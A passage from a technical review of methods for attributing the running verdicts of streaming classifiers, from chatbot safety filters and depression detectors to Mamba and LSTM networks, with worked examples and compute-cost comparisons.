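Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, deal with restatement by replacing a user turn with a neutral one, keeping the other user turns and having the chatbot write its replies again, so that it can't restate the original turn. If the unsafe score falls by at least 0.40, they label the turn as strong evidence. However, this measures how the turn affected the whole conversation, including the chatbot's behaviour, whereas deletion measures how the classifier uses the turn in the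 conversation that took place.

MTAG-Probe, a network trained on these labels, identifies the user turns behind an "unsafe" verdict. Two people marked the essential turns in 117 unsafe conversations. In 99.1% of these conversations, the network's selection included at least one turn marked by each person, though not necessarily the same turn for both. The figure was 70.9% for leave-one-turn-out and 34.8% for random choice. Training on such labels can therefore improve the selection, but the comparison covers only finished, mostly synthetic conversations, and only user turns could receive credit.

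The same experiments show that a better detector can be worse at attribution. Removing the part of the network that relates turns to one another raised its detection score from 94.5 to 97.5. But without that part, deleting the evidence the network ranked highest, up to 15% of the user's words, changed its verdict from unsafe to safe in only 17.0% of cases, down from 48.4%.

A causal classifier would also allow a computational shortcut that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use for a model's written reasoning in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They delete one step, run the model once over the rest and record how much the log-likelihood of every later step changes. They average over the tokens in each later step so that long steps don't show larger changes merely because of their length. If the classifier produces a class score at the end of each turn, one run without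 turn $i$ would likewise give that turn's leave-one-out score in every later row, which is its complete influence trajectory. Class scores need no length correction because each is a single number, however long the turn.

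## Reading influence from the model's running state

Deleting a turn and rerunning the classifier gives that turn's complete influence trajectory, but requires a separate run for each turn. Some architectures don't need these extra runs because their running state is a sum with one term per input. An explainer can keep the terms separate and update them as each new input arrives. The terms are exact for a classifier that adds up word scores and for a single linear recurrence, but only approximate for most current networks.

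### Adding up word scores

SS3, the classifier that Burdisso and colleagues built for early depression detection, gives each word $w$ a score between 0 and 1 for each category $c$:

$$\mathrm{gv}(w,c) = \left(\frac{n_{w,c}}{\max_{v} n_{v,c}}\right)^{\sigma} \cdot \mathrm{sg}(w,c) \cdot \mathrm{sn}(w,c).$$

The first factor compares $n_{w,c}$, the word's count in the category's training texts, with the count of the most frequent word there. The team set the exponent $\sigma$ to 0.455, which is close to taking a square root and narrows the gap between common and rare words. The significance, sg, is near 1 if the word is clearly more frequent in this category than in most others, and near 0 if it is about equally frequent everywhere. The sanction, sn, lowers the score of a word that is significant for several categories. In the team's example, "the" has a frequency factor of 0.92 but a significance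 of 0.05, so its score is about 0.05. "Apple" scores $0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ for technology, with a sanction of 0.6 because the word is also significant for other categories.

When a user writes a post, SS3 scores its words and adds the scores to two running totals, one for "depressed" and one for "not depressed". It never reprocesses old posts. In a test that classified users after every post, SS3 took 3.7 minutes for the whole test set. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that had to rebuild its input from the full history each time, took 73.9 minutes.

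The simpler of two stopping rules flags a user as soon as the "depressed" total exceeds the other, which means that the margin

$$m_t = \sum_{j \le t} \big[\mathrm{gv}(w_j, \text{depressed}) - \mathrm{gv}(w_j, \text{not depressed})\big]$$

is above zero. Each bracket is one word's attribution, and its column in the influence table is constant. For one user, the totals crossed after the 66th post. The team's display colours posts, sentences and words by their scores, so a moderator could go from the alert to the 60th post, in which the user described suicidal thoughts.

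The other rule also flags a user if the "depressed" total grew at least four times as much as the "not depressed" total in the latest batch of posts. It catches people whose earlier posts gave "not depressed" a large lead, but it changes what needs explaining, because such an alert depends only on the latest batch. It also causes false alarms when both changes are tiny, since a rise of 0.04 is four times a rise of 0.01.

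### Adding word sequences

SS3 scores each word separately, so it can't represent the combined effect of "kill" and "myself", and "not" can't reverse the score of a later "good". *τ-SS3* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) extends the method to sequences of up to three words. During training, it counts sequences in a prefix tree, where "machine learning" is a branch below "machine". During classification, it follows the tree for as long as the text matches and chooses the sequence with the highest score. It then adds up the scores of the chosen sequences, as SS3 does with single words.

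On a live stream, this allows small revisions to recent scores. When "myself" arrives after "kill", the score for the pair replaces the score for "kill". Sequences have at most three words, so a score is final after two more words. They also stop at punctuation, so τ-SS3 still can't learn that "if you are asleep" turns the praise in a film review into a joke.

The team ran both classifiers on eRisk data after the competitions had ended. The error measure, ERDE, is 1 for a missed depressed user, about 0.13 for a false alarm, and between 0 and 1 for a correct alarm, depending on the delay. In the version called ERDE₅₀, the penalty for a correct alarm rises steeply around the 50th post, so a much later alarm is penalized as heavily as a miss. The table gives the average as a percentage, and lower is better.

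| Task | Best competition entry | SS3 | τ-SS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 2017 | 9.68 | 8.12 | 7.70 |
| Depression, 2018 | 6.44 | 6.35 | 6.17 |
| Anorexia, 2018 | 5.96 | 6.69 | 6.26 |

A system that never raised an alarm would score 13.0% on the 2017 data, because 52 of the 401 test users were in the depressed group. Both classifiers clearly beat that on ERDE₅₀. On ERDE₅, which requires an alarm within about five posts, they scored 12.6%, the best result in the comparison but only slightly better than never raising an alarm. This was partly because the competition released each user's history in tenths, and the first tenth often contained more than five posts.

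Burdisso and colleagues describe the gains from word sequences as not significant. On the 2017 data, recall rose from 0.63 to 0.77, while precision fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.43. (The paper's sentence on these results swaps recall and F1.) The clearer benefit is in the explanations, which now highlight "kill myself" as a unit. Both papers appeared in 2019, so the comparisons don't include current language models.

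### Carrying one vector per input

State-space models replace the fixed totals with a state that can fade. A single layer updates its state $h_t$ and output $y_t$ by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the new input enters and $C_t$ how the layer reads the state. To follow the influence of input $i$, an explainer stores its own part of the state as a vector $v_{t,i}$ and updates it by the same rule:

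$$v_{i,i} = B_i x_i, \qquad v_{t,i} = A_t v_{t-1,i}, \qquad \phi_{t,i} = C_t v_{t,i}.$$

If the state starts at zero, the vectors add up to $h_t$ and the attributions add up to $y_t$, so each row of the influence table is complete.

Take a state with a single number, $B = C = 1$ and $A = 0.9$. An input of 1 has an influence of 1 on arrival, 0.9 one step later, 0.35 after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty. If $A_t$ is zero at any step, the influence becomes zero and stays zero, because every later value is a multiple of it. If $C_t$ is zero instead, the influence on the current output disappears, but the vector remains in the state and a later $C_t$ can read it again. An operator can't tell these cases apart from the attributions alone, but the stored vectors show whether the model has erased an input or is just not using it at the moment.

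#### Influence in Mamba

In Mamba, a widely used state-space model for text, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, which lets the model keep some words and discard others. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, wrote out the recurrence and obtained the weight of input $j$ in output $i$:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j .$$

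Multiplying this weight by $x_j$ gives the attribution above. The weights form a triangular matrix like the attention weights of a transformer, but they can be negative, and a row need not add up to one. A Mamba layer has one such matrix for each of its many channels.

Mamba computes each $A_k$ as $\exp(\Delta_k A)$, where $A$ is a fixed diagonal matrix and $\Delta_k$ is a step size that depends on the input. The product of these matrices is therefore the exponential of $A$ times the sum of the step sizes. An explainer can keep a running total of the step sizes, record the total when each input arrives, and calculate how far an input has faded only when someone asks, instead of updating hundreds of vectors at every step.

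#### Where the classifier reads the state

The recursion gives an input's influence on the current output, but some classifiers average the outputs of all positions before deciding. For these classifiers, measuring influence on the final state makes early inputs look unimportant, which *X-VMamba* (2025) describes as an artifact of the analysis. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) notes that vision models usually average this way, and instead adds up an input's influence over all later outputs.

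The choice can reverse the ranking of inputs by influence. In the scalar example with eleven inputs of 1, the first input has an influence of 0.35 on the final state and the newest has 1. On the average of the eleven outputs, the first has an influence of 0.62 and the newest only 0.09, because the newest has contributed to just one output. The explainer can handle the average with one extra running sum per input.

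### Credit for the gate

The decomposition treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as fixed numbers, although they depend partly on the inputs. Suppose the first input adds 1 to an empty state. The second adds nothing but erases the 1 by setting $A_2$ to zero, as the words "only joking" might. The output is 0, and the decomposition attributes 0 to each input. These attributions sum correctly to the output, but they don't show that the second input erased the first one's contribution. Without the second input, the state would have kept the 1, so that input's leave-one-out score is −1. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the first input and −0.5 for the second.

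*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) gives an explicit rule for dividing this kind of credit. When a layer multiplies two or three quantities, the method compares each quantity with its value for a reference input and splits their interaction equally. In the example, with a reference state of 0 and a reference gate of 1, the rule gives 0.5 to the old state and −0.5 to the gate. These credits match Shapley values for a single product, but not for the whole network.

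On VMamba, an image classifier, the method's scores added up to the change in the class score to within rounding error, but the effects of intervening on individual mechanisms did not add up in the same way. The method ranked pixels better than an older method, MambaLRP, when the test replaced pixels with the average colour, and about as well when it used blurred replacements. It also requires a run on the reference input and a backward pass, so it does not provide the low-compute update that a running explanation needs.

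### Stacked layers

In a complete Mamba block, a short convolution mixes each input with a few of its predecessors, and an activation function called SiLU transforms the result before it enters the recurrence. The block then multiplies the recurrence's output by a gate computed from the current input. The next block computes its own $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from this product.

SiLU alone breaks exact additivity. It maps 1 to 0.73 and 2 to 1.76, so two words that each contribute 1 produce 1.76 together but 1.46 if we transform them separately. Of the approximations Pitorro and Treviso (2025) tried in *LaTIM*, applying SiLU to each word's part separately still gave the smallest error. They also trained versions of Mamba without this SiLU. The block's output then split into word contributions with no error, and the models performed about as well on their tasks. An operator could make the same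 change when training a new classifier, but it doesn't help with one that is already running.

On a copying task, where the correct source of each output word is known, LaTIM's best version had an AUC of 0.98 on Mamba-2, compared with 0.79 for Ali's attention matrices. On the original Mamba, the scores were much closer, at 0.88 and 0.84.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places where multiplying gradients by inputs fails to preserve the total attribution: SiLU, the input-dependent coefficients of the recurrence, and the output gate, which doubles the total. To correct this, it treats part of SiLU and all the recurrence coefficients as constants, and halves the signal at the gate. Some discrepancy remains because the network has constant terms that belong to no input.

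They then removed words from film reviews in order of relevance and compared the effect of removing the least relevant words first with that of removing the most relevant first. The difference was 1.978 for MambaLRP and 0.857 for integrated gradients. When they passed credit through the recurrence coefficients in the ordinary way, MambaLRP's difference fell to 0.577. Ignoring the gate's share thus gave a much better ranking than a plain gradient, though it can miss an input that erases another.

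#### One forward pass for a whole stack

MambaLRP needs a backward pass for every prediction it explains. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the linear recursion to split the state into contributions from each input during the forward pass. It does this in each block for the state at the position the classifier reads, then estimates how much each contribution moves the class score. Adding these estimates across blocks gives one score per input.

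The split is exact within a block, but the estimate does not account for how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. A block shifts the network's running representation by a median of 24% of its length, and the first block shifts it by 97%. A gradient taken at one point describes such large shifts poorly, so Trędowicz and colleagues average it over the path that each block covers.

On a video classifier called VideoMamba, the memory-saving version of READ took 172 milliseconds and 0.06 GB of memory on top of an ordinary prediction, while an optimised version of MambaLRP took 143 milliseconds and 7.01 GB. READ was better at finding the important frames on two of three video collections, and MambaLRP was better at finding the relevant parts of the picture on all three. On one collection, MambaLRP gave its highest score to the first frame in 67% of clips and READ did so in 28%, compared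 with about 6% expected by chance. VideoMamba reads each clip in both directions, so neither the figures nor the method applies directly to a classifier that must decide before the clip ends. Trędowicz and colleagues did not test any other architecture.

### Carrying derivatives through a nonlinear network

An ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its whole state at every step:

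$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

leaving out the constant term. The state is no longer a sum of separate inputs. But we can still ask how much it would change if an earlier input changed slightly. The answer is the Jacobian $J_{t,i} = \partial h_t / \partial x_i$, a table of derivatives with one row per number in the state and one column per number in the input. The chain rule updates it from one step to the next:

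$$J_{i,i} = D_i U, \qquad J_{t,i} = D_t W J_{t-1,i},$$

where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $1 - h_t^2$. The attribution is then the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from its baseline value $b_i$:

$$\phi_{t,i} = \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial h_t}\, J_{t,i}\,(x_i - b_i).$$

Because $x_i - b_i$ never changes after the input arrives, the explainer can multiply by it at once and carry the vector $J_{t,i}(x_i - b_i)$ instead of the full table. This saves a great deal of work. For a state of 256 numbers, inputs of 100 numbers and a prefix of 500 inputs, the approximate figures are:

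| Method | Numbers stored | Multiplications for the newest row |
|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobians, carried forward | 12.8 million | 3.3 billion |
| One vector per input, carried forward | 128,000 | 33 million |
| Backward pass through the stored states | 128,000 | 33 million |
| One vector per input, diagonal linear recurrence | 128,000 | 128,000 |

Carrying vectors forward takes about as much computation and memory as running a backward pass at every step. It is faster on parallel hardware, because a computer can update all 500 vectors at once, whereas a backward pass must go through the 500 steps one after another. The backward pass is better for a monitor that explains only its alerts, because one pass at step 500 takes 33 million multiplications, while keeping the vectors up to date from the first step takes about 8 billion in total.

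The idea comes from real-time recurrent learning, a training method from 1989 that carries forward the derivatives of the state with respect to the network's weights. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) describes this gradient as exact and available at every step without stored history. According to *A Practical Sparse Approximation for Real Time Recurrent Learning* (2020), the update multiplies the computation of the forward pass by the number of weights. *Brain-Inspired Learning on Neuromorphic Substrates* (2020) puts it at the order of $k^4$ operations per step for $k$ neurons, regardless of the sequence's length. Attribution instead uses derivatives with respect to the inputs. A single input has far fewer numbers than the network has weights, but every step adds another input, so the computation per step grows with the prefix.

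Unlike the split into contributions, the recursion also handles stacked recurrent layers exactly, because we can treat the states of all the layers as one large state. Attention layers are harder because they store results for every earlier position, so the explainer would need a vector for each pair of positions. This difficulty applies to HaloGuard 2.0, which has six attention layers.

Gradients multiplied by inputs are generally not complete, but integrated gradients are, and the recursion can produce them too because a new input doesn't change the existing blends of the baseline and the actual sequence. An explainer could run 20 copies of the network, each on a different blend, carry the vectors in every copy and average the results. This would take about 20 times the computation.

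### Inputs that matter without a gradient

A product of many factors below 1 soon becomes tiny, so gradients with respect to early inputs tend to vanish. In the linear example with $A = 0.9$, the small gradient is correct because the input's effect has faded. In a nonlinear network, however, an input that decided the outcome can also have a tiny gradient.

A one-number state with the update $h_t = \tanh(5h_{t-1} + x_t)$ acts as a switch that stays near −1 or near +1. Starting from −1, an input of 8 moves it to $\tanh(3) = 0.995$, and it remains near +1 as long as the later inputs are zero. If that input were deleted, the state would still be near −1. But the gradient of the state with respect to that input is only about 0.01 when the input arrives, and each later step multiplies it by about 0.001, so after two more steps it is around 0.00000001. The gradient correctly shows that a slightly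 larger or smaller input would make almost no difference, but it doesn't show whether the alert would have happened without that input.

A trajectory of gradients would show this input fading almost immediately, although the network still retains it perfectly. Integrated gradients can recover the effect, because the switch flips somewhere on the path from 0 to 8, and the gradient is large there. But the flip occupies a narrower part of the path with each further step, so a coarse set of points may miss it. If it does, the error is detectable because the attributions do not add up to the change in the prediction. Removing the input and running the network again avoids the problem.

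### Splitting the memory of an LSTM

LSTMs, the recurrent networks in several of the hospital studies, were designed to reduce vanishing gradients. Each has a memory, called the cell state, with an update that looks much like the linear recurrence:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t .$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ enters. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, wrote the final cell state as a sum over words:

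$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_{j,T}, \qquad e_{j,T} = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot \tilde{c}_j .$$

As each new word arrives, an explainer multiplies each earlier word's term by the newest forget gate and adds a term for the new word. The gated recurrent unit in PGuard has the same form, with $1 - u_t$ as its forget gate.

Because the class score depends on $\tanh(c_T)$ rather than $c_T$, Murdoch and Szlam add up the terms in word order and credit each word with the resulting change in the tanh. They compared this with a simpler score, the change in $\tanh(c)$ when the network read the word. For example, suppose the first word puts 1 into an empty cell. At the second word, the forget gate halves this to 0.5 and the word adds 0.2, which leaves 0.7.

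| Score | First word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the word was read | 0.76 | −0.16 | 0.60 |
| Additive decomposition | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The simpler score attributes the forgetting to the second word and gives that word a negative value, as a prefix difference would. The decomposition instead reduces the first word's value, so it revises the values of earlier inputs. The output gate at the current step then scales both scores in the same way.

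To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam collected phrases that consistently scored high for one class and built a simple classifier that searched for them. On long restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the classifier was right 86.5% of the time with phrases from the decomposition, 81.2% with the simpler score and 65.0% with gradients. The LSTM reached 95.3%. On single sentences from film reviews, the simpler score did slightly better than the decomposition (77.4% to 76.2%), probably because the network has less to forget in a short text. These results show that the scores pick out sensible phrases on average, but they don't test the explanation of any individual prediction.

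The decomposition has the same weakness as the one for Mamba, since it treats the gates as fixed. In "not good", the word "not" can change how the gates let "good" into the memory, and the decomposition then attributes the result to "good". *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) addresses this by splitting the output into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves other words. The paper's reasoning is that LSTMs represent interactions through their gates. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) extends additive scores to gated recurrent units, including networks that read the text in both directions, which is impossible with a live stream.

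#### Building the split into the network

*DeLELSTM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the LSTM architecture to separate recent from older influence at every step. It runs a second LSTM alongside an ordinary one, with a separate state for each variable, such as temperature or wind speed. At each step, a least-squares fit approximates the ordinary LSTM's state as a weighted sum of each variable's previous state and the latest change in that state. The network predicts from this approximation, so the weights are part of the calculation that produces the prediction. The method classes a variable's influence as mainly immediate if the weight on the latest change is large compared with the weight on the previous state.

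The result is two numbers per variable at each step, however long the record. However, the "previous state" covers everything before the current step, so a reader can learn that older temperatures matter but not which ones. The importance scores also use only the size of the weights, so a large weight on a state close to zero counts as important even though it contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Wang and colleagues designed the network for forecasting, and using it would mean replacing the existing classifier.

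### What DeepACTIF gives up for speed

DeepACTIF, by Hosp (2025), in *DeepACTIF*, uses neither gradients nor removals. It records the internal activations of an LSTM, relates them to the input features and gives each feature $f$ the score

$$s_f = \frac{\mu_f}{\sigma_f + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_f$ is the mean activation over all time steps and all sequences, $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature ranks high if its activation is strong and steady.

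Hosp tested DeepACTIF on three collections of eye-tracking data, with networks that estimate how far away a person is looking. For each attribution method, he retrained the network on only the features that method ranked highest. With the top 10% of features, the average error was 10.73 for DeepACTIF, 16.51 for the best version of DeepLIFT and 26.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. These differences are less certain than the averages alone would indicate, because the paper's significance test showed no clear difference at 10% between DeepACTIF and a fast version of SHAP ($p = 0.41$), even though that version's average error was 24.62.

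The calculation took 6.15 seconds and used 907 MB of memory per person, compared with 9.38 seconds and 2,364 MB for integrated gradients and 65 seconds for the most precise version of SHAP. The paper describes the savings as "orders of magnitude", but integrated gradients took only about 1.5 times as long and used about 2.6 times as much memory.

However, the method provides almost none of the information needed to explain an alert. It averages over time and over sequences, which leaves one feature ranking for the whole data set, so it can't show which features mattered for a particular prediction or how their influence changed over time. The score doesn't involve the model's output, so it can't show whether a feature raised or lowered that output. Retraining on the selected features tests whether they are useful to a new network, not whether the original network relied on them.

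DeepACTIF's preference for steady activations is a particular problem in monitoring. A feature with a mean activation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores about 10. A feature that is quiet for most patients but very strong in a crisis, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.5. DeepACTIF could help a developer choose which sensors to keep on a small device, but it would rank the signal behind a sudden alarm near the bottom.

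## What it costs to keep an explanation current

DeepACTIF is fast partly because it computes one ranking for a whole data set. An explanation of a running prediction, by contrast, goes out of date when the next input arrives, and recomputing it at every step can take tens of thousands of times as much work as making the predictions. Reusing stored results avoids most of this work, and explaining only the predictions that someone asks about can avoid much of the rest.

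### Counting the work for 500 tokens

A convenient unit is the token evaluation, which means running the model on one token at one position. A causal model that stores its intermediate results needs 500 of them to classify a 500-token reply at every step, and prefix differences need no more. (Later tokens take slightly more work because attention covers more positions. The counts below ignore this.)

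Leave-one-out scores are much more expensive. At step $t$ there are $t$ tokens to remove, and each removal leaves a sequence of $t-1$ tokens to run. Over a reply of $T$ tokens this adds up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t(t-1) = \frac{T^3 - T}{3} \approx \frac{T^3}{3},$$

or about 42 million evaluations for 500 tokens.

Nearly all of this is repetition. If an explainer removes token 200 at step 400 and again at step 401, the two shortened sequences differ only in their last token. The explainer can keep the model's stored results, called a cache, from the earlier run and process only the new token. It therefore keeps one cached copy for each removed token and feeds every copy each new token as it arrives. Copy $i$ skips token $i$ and processes everything after it, which gives a total of

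$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} (T-i) = \frac{T(T-1)}{2} \approx \frac{T^2}{2},$$

or about 125,000 evaluations, 334 times fewer.

A copy with a missing token can reuse the cached states before that token, because in a causal model they contain no information from it. The copy must recompute the later states, because attention has already mixed the token into them. In "not good", the state at "good" already reflects "not", so deleting only the cache entry for "not" would not remove its influence. Deleting the token from the sequence also moves every later token one place to the left, which changes its position marker. Replacing the token with a blank avoids this shift, but each copy must then process the blank too.

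Keeping the explanation current takes more memory, since step 500 needs up to 500 caches. The copies can share the entries before each gap, but they still need about 125,000 entries of their own, compared with 500 for the original sequence. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer and token, the ordinary cache takes 66 MB and the copies take 16 GB. Recurrent layers need less memory because each copy keeps one state of fixed size. A graphics processor can advance the copies together, much as it processes many users' requests at once, but by the end one reply with an explanation uses about as much capacity as 500 replies without one.

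#### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients with 50 points takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes for each row of the influence table. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the inputs takes about as much work as a forward pass, so all 500 rows take about 12.5 million evaluations. The blends of baseline and text at earlier positions don't change when a token arrives, so caching each of the 50 points reduces the forward evaluations to 25,000. The backward passes still take 6.3 million, because each new prediction requires a new pass back through all the earlier tokens.

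Suppose the explainer samples Shapley values with 25 random orders, the number DeltaSHAP uses. Row $t$ then takes $25t$ predictions on prefixes of $t$ tokens, and the whole table takes over a billion evaluations. If the model is causal and the reply is complete, the table takes only 3.1 million. The explainer starts with 500 blanks and switches the real tokens on in a random order. Switching on token $i$ affects only positions $i$ to 500, and the change in the prediction at each of these positions is the token's contribution in that row. One order over all 500 tokens therefore also gives a random order for every shorter prefix. On a live stream, this method would need a cache for every stage of every order, or about 12,500 caches.

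| Method | All 500 rows, nothing reused | All 500 rows, with reuse | Row 500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 42 million | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 12.5 million | 6.3 million | 50,000 |
| Shapley values, 25 orders | 1.04 billion | 3.1 million | 3.1 million |

For leave-one-out and Shapley values, computing the last row takes as much work as computing the whole table, because the runs that produce the last row also produce every earlier one. Integrated gradients take less computation for one late row, while leave-one-out takes far less for complete trajectories.

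### Measured times in patient monitoring

Most published timings are for patient-monitoring models, which are far smaller than language models. Kim and colleagues timed SWING and 14 other methods on the 48-hour LSTM from their main comparison, but they don't name the graphics processor they used.

| Method | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 |
| TIMING | 0.10 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.11 |
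| GradSHAP | 0.18 |
| SWING | 0.35 |
| WinIT | 0.68 |
| Occlusion | 1.66 |
| FIT | 1.90 |
| ExtrMask (learns a mask for each case) | 65.33 |

SWING and integrated gradients each used 448 MB of memory, and GradSHAP and DeepLIFT each used 438 MB. The paper concludes that SWING adds no computational overhead, but SWING took more than four times as long as integrated gradients, and the paper lists the overhead among its limitations. The extra time is understandable because SWING follows four paths with 50 points each. A live monitor could save about half of it when the two predictions are an hour apart, because one of the four paths then has length zero and another is identical to a path from the previous hour's explanation.

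Kim and colleagues report that DeltaSHAP cuts runtime by 33% on the MIMIC-III task, from 0.03 seconds for the next fastest methods to 0.02, again on an unnamed graphics processor. Because these times are rounded to the nearest hundredth of a second, the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to 57%. A second table in the paper gives 0.05 seconds for the same default setting, which would make DeltaSHAP slower than DeepLIFT. DeltaSHAP also computes fewer scores than SWING, because it scores only the newest hour.

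Timings from different papers are hard to compare, even when the same team measured them. FIT took 0.12 seconds in the DeltaSHAP paper and 1.90 seconds in the SWING paper, while occlusion with sampled values took 39.62 seconds in the first and 1.78 seconds in the second. Both papers used an LSTM and MIMIC-III, though they explained different quantities.

These differences in speed hardly matter if explanations are updated hourly. One processor that takes 0.35 seconds per patient can explain predictions for about 10,000 patients an hour, and even ExtrMask could handle 55. The DeltaSHAP paper calls methods that use generative models impractical in time-sensitive clinical settings, but it reports times of only 0.12 and 0.30 seconds for FIT and WinIT, which use such models. A hospital should choose between these methods by the quality of their explanations.

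Token-by-token generation leaves much less time for each explanation. At speeds from 20 to 320 tokens per second, a new token arrives every 50 to 3 milliseconds. A method that takes 0.35 seconds falls 7 tokens behind at the slowest of these speeds and 112 at the fastest. The lag would be longer for a larger model, since 0.35 seconds is the time for a small LSTM. The safety filter HaloGuard 2.0 needs about 22 milliseconds to compute one prediction, not counting any explanation.

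### Explaining fewer units

One way to save time is to divide the sequence into fewer pieces. *TimeSHAP* (2021), by Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, estimates Shapley values for recurrent networks. It works backwards from the newest event until the older events together have only a small Shapley value, then treats those older events as a single input.

If an explainer merges the oldest 450 of 500 tokens into one block, a row of leave-one-out scores takes 1,275 evaluations instead of 125,000, but the explanation no longer shows which of the merged tokens mattered. The test for merging can also hide strong evidence, because old events that contribute +0.4 and −0.4 add up to zero and can be merged. On a live stream, a block that seemed unimportant may matter later. For example, if the end of a film review shows that earlier praise was sarcastic, the explainer has to reopen the block that contains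 the praise. DynSurvX chooses the blocks as it goes, splitting a patient's history only where the scores are high, but it can also miss effects that cancel out.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, which merges outputs instead of inputs. It explains how an earlier text led to a whole stretch of generated text. Existing methods explain the stretch one token at a time, so their computation grows with the square of its length. FlashTrace computes one attribution for the entire stretch in a single pass, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. In tests on long documents and multi-step reasoning, it was over 130 times faster than existing methods, which the paper describes as a reduction from hours to seconds. Like Tokengeist, FlashTrace traces credit back through the model's intermediate text to the original input, and even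 one extra step of tracing improved the results substantially.

A streaming classifier could use the same idea to explain the sum of several running predictions. Because integrated gradients are linear in the model, one set of 50 forward and backward passes gives the column totals of the influence table. This takes 50,000 evaluations instead of 6.3 million for the separate rows. However, the totals don't include the trajectories, so they don't show reversals.

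*SentGuard* reduces the number of predictions by checking a reply after each sentence. A buffer holds back the newest sentence while a separate 4-billion-parameter model checks it and the chatbot writes the next one. In a simulated replay, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the reply. With the buffer, the delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because writing a sentence took longer than checking one. At 320 tokens per second, the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

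The guard outputs a risk level, harm categories and a safety verdict, but it doesn't attribute the verdict to particular sentences. An explainer could still work sentence by sentence, as the guard does. For a 500-token reply with ten-token sentences, removing one sentence at a time takes 12,250 evaluations and at most 50 caches, a tenth of the figures for single tokens. The buffer would also give the explainer time to run, but only half a second per sentence at 20 tokens per second and 62.5 milliseconds at 160. The explanation would lose any detail below the sentence level, and the reader would have to wait for the first sentence to pass.

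### Explaining fewer cases

*PGuard* can reduce work by computing a risk score only at every tenth token. It still updates its internal state at every token, so each score covers the whole prefix. On the largest model tested, with 122 billion parameters, this cut the simplest version's loss of output speed from 1.50% to 0.76%. However, an alarm may come up to nine tokens late, and each prefix difference covers ten tokens instead of one.

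PGuard can also send only the replies it flags to a slower model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set, the slower model had to check just 0.215% of replies, and the system blocked 0.056% after that check. On a set of jailbreak attempts, adding the second stage raised the F1 score from 95.2 to 96.7. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of harmful cases caught stayed the same, because the second model never receives the cases that the first one misses.

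How much this saves depends on the traffic. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, versions of PGuard built on smaller models flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of replies, over 20 times the Alpaca rate. For 500-token replies, running leave-one-out only on the flagged ones adds an average of about 270 token evaluations per reply, flagged or not, at the Alpaca rate and 6,200 at a rate of 5%, compared with 500 for classifying the reply.

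Neither stage of PGuard produces attributions. The first outputs risk scores, and the second outputs another model's written reasons for its own verdict. Those reasons may help a moderator judge the reply, but they are not evidence of why the first model's score crossed its threshold.

Staged systems of this kind predate language-model filters. Rafiq, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Factors Influencing the Latency of Cyberbullying Detection*, built one for comments on the video network Vine. A quick predictor used facts about the person posting and the video's caption to decide which videos to check first. It gave high priority to 93% of the bullying cases among 983 labelled videos, although only 44% of its high-priority videos were bullying cases. A slower classifier then updated its totals, such as the number of negative comments, using only the new comments.

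In this system, a case that the predictor misses only waits longer, because the classifier eventually processes every video. Explanations could wait in a similar queue, with alerts explained first and other cases when the processor is free. Rafiq and colleagues used logistic regression as the classifier, so multiplying each total by its weight would have given exact contributions to the log-odds with almost no extra computation, but the system reported only a probability.

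### Computing a row after the alert

Row $t$ of the influence table depends only on the model and the first $t$ inputs, so an explainer can compute it minutes or months after the alert and get the same numbers as at the time, as long as it uses no later inputs. WinIT's published average is an exception because it includes later predictions.

Waiting also makes the computation easier. Leave-one-out scores still take 125,000 evaluations, but the explainer can work through the copies one after another, so it needs only one additional cache instead of 500. It can also feed the rest of a stored text to each copy in a single pass, while live copies have to take one token at a time. For recurrent networks, running one backward pass at the alert takes far less work than carrying derivatives forward from the start.

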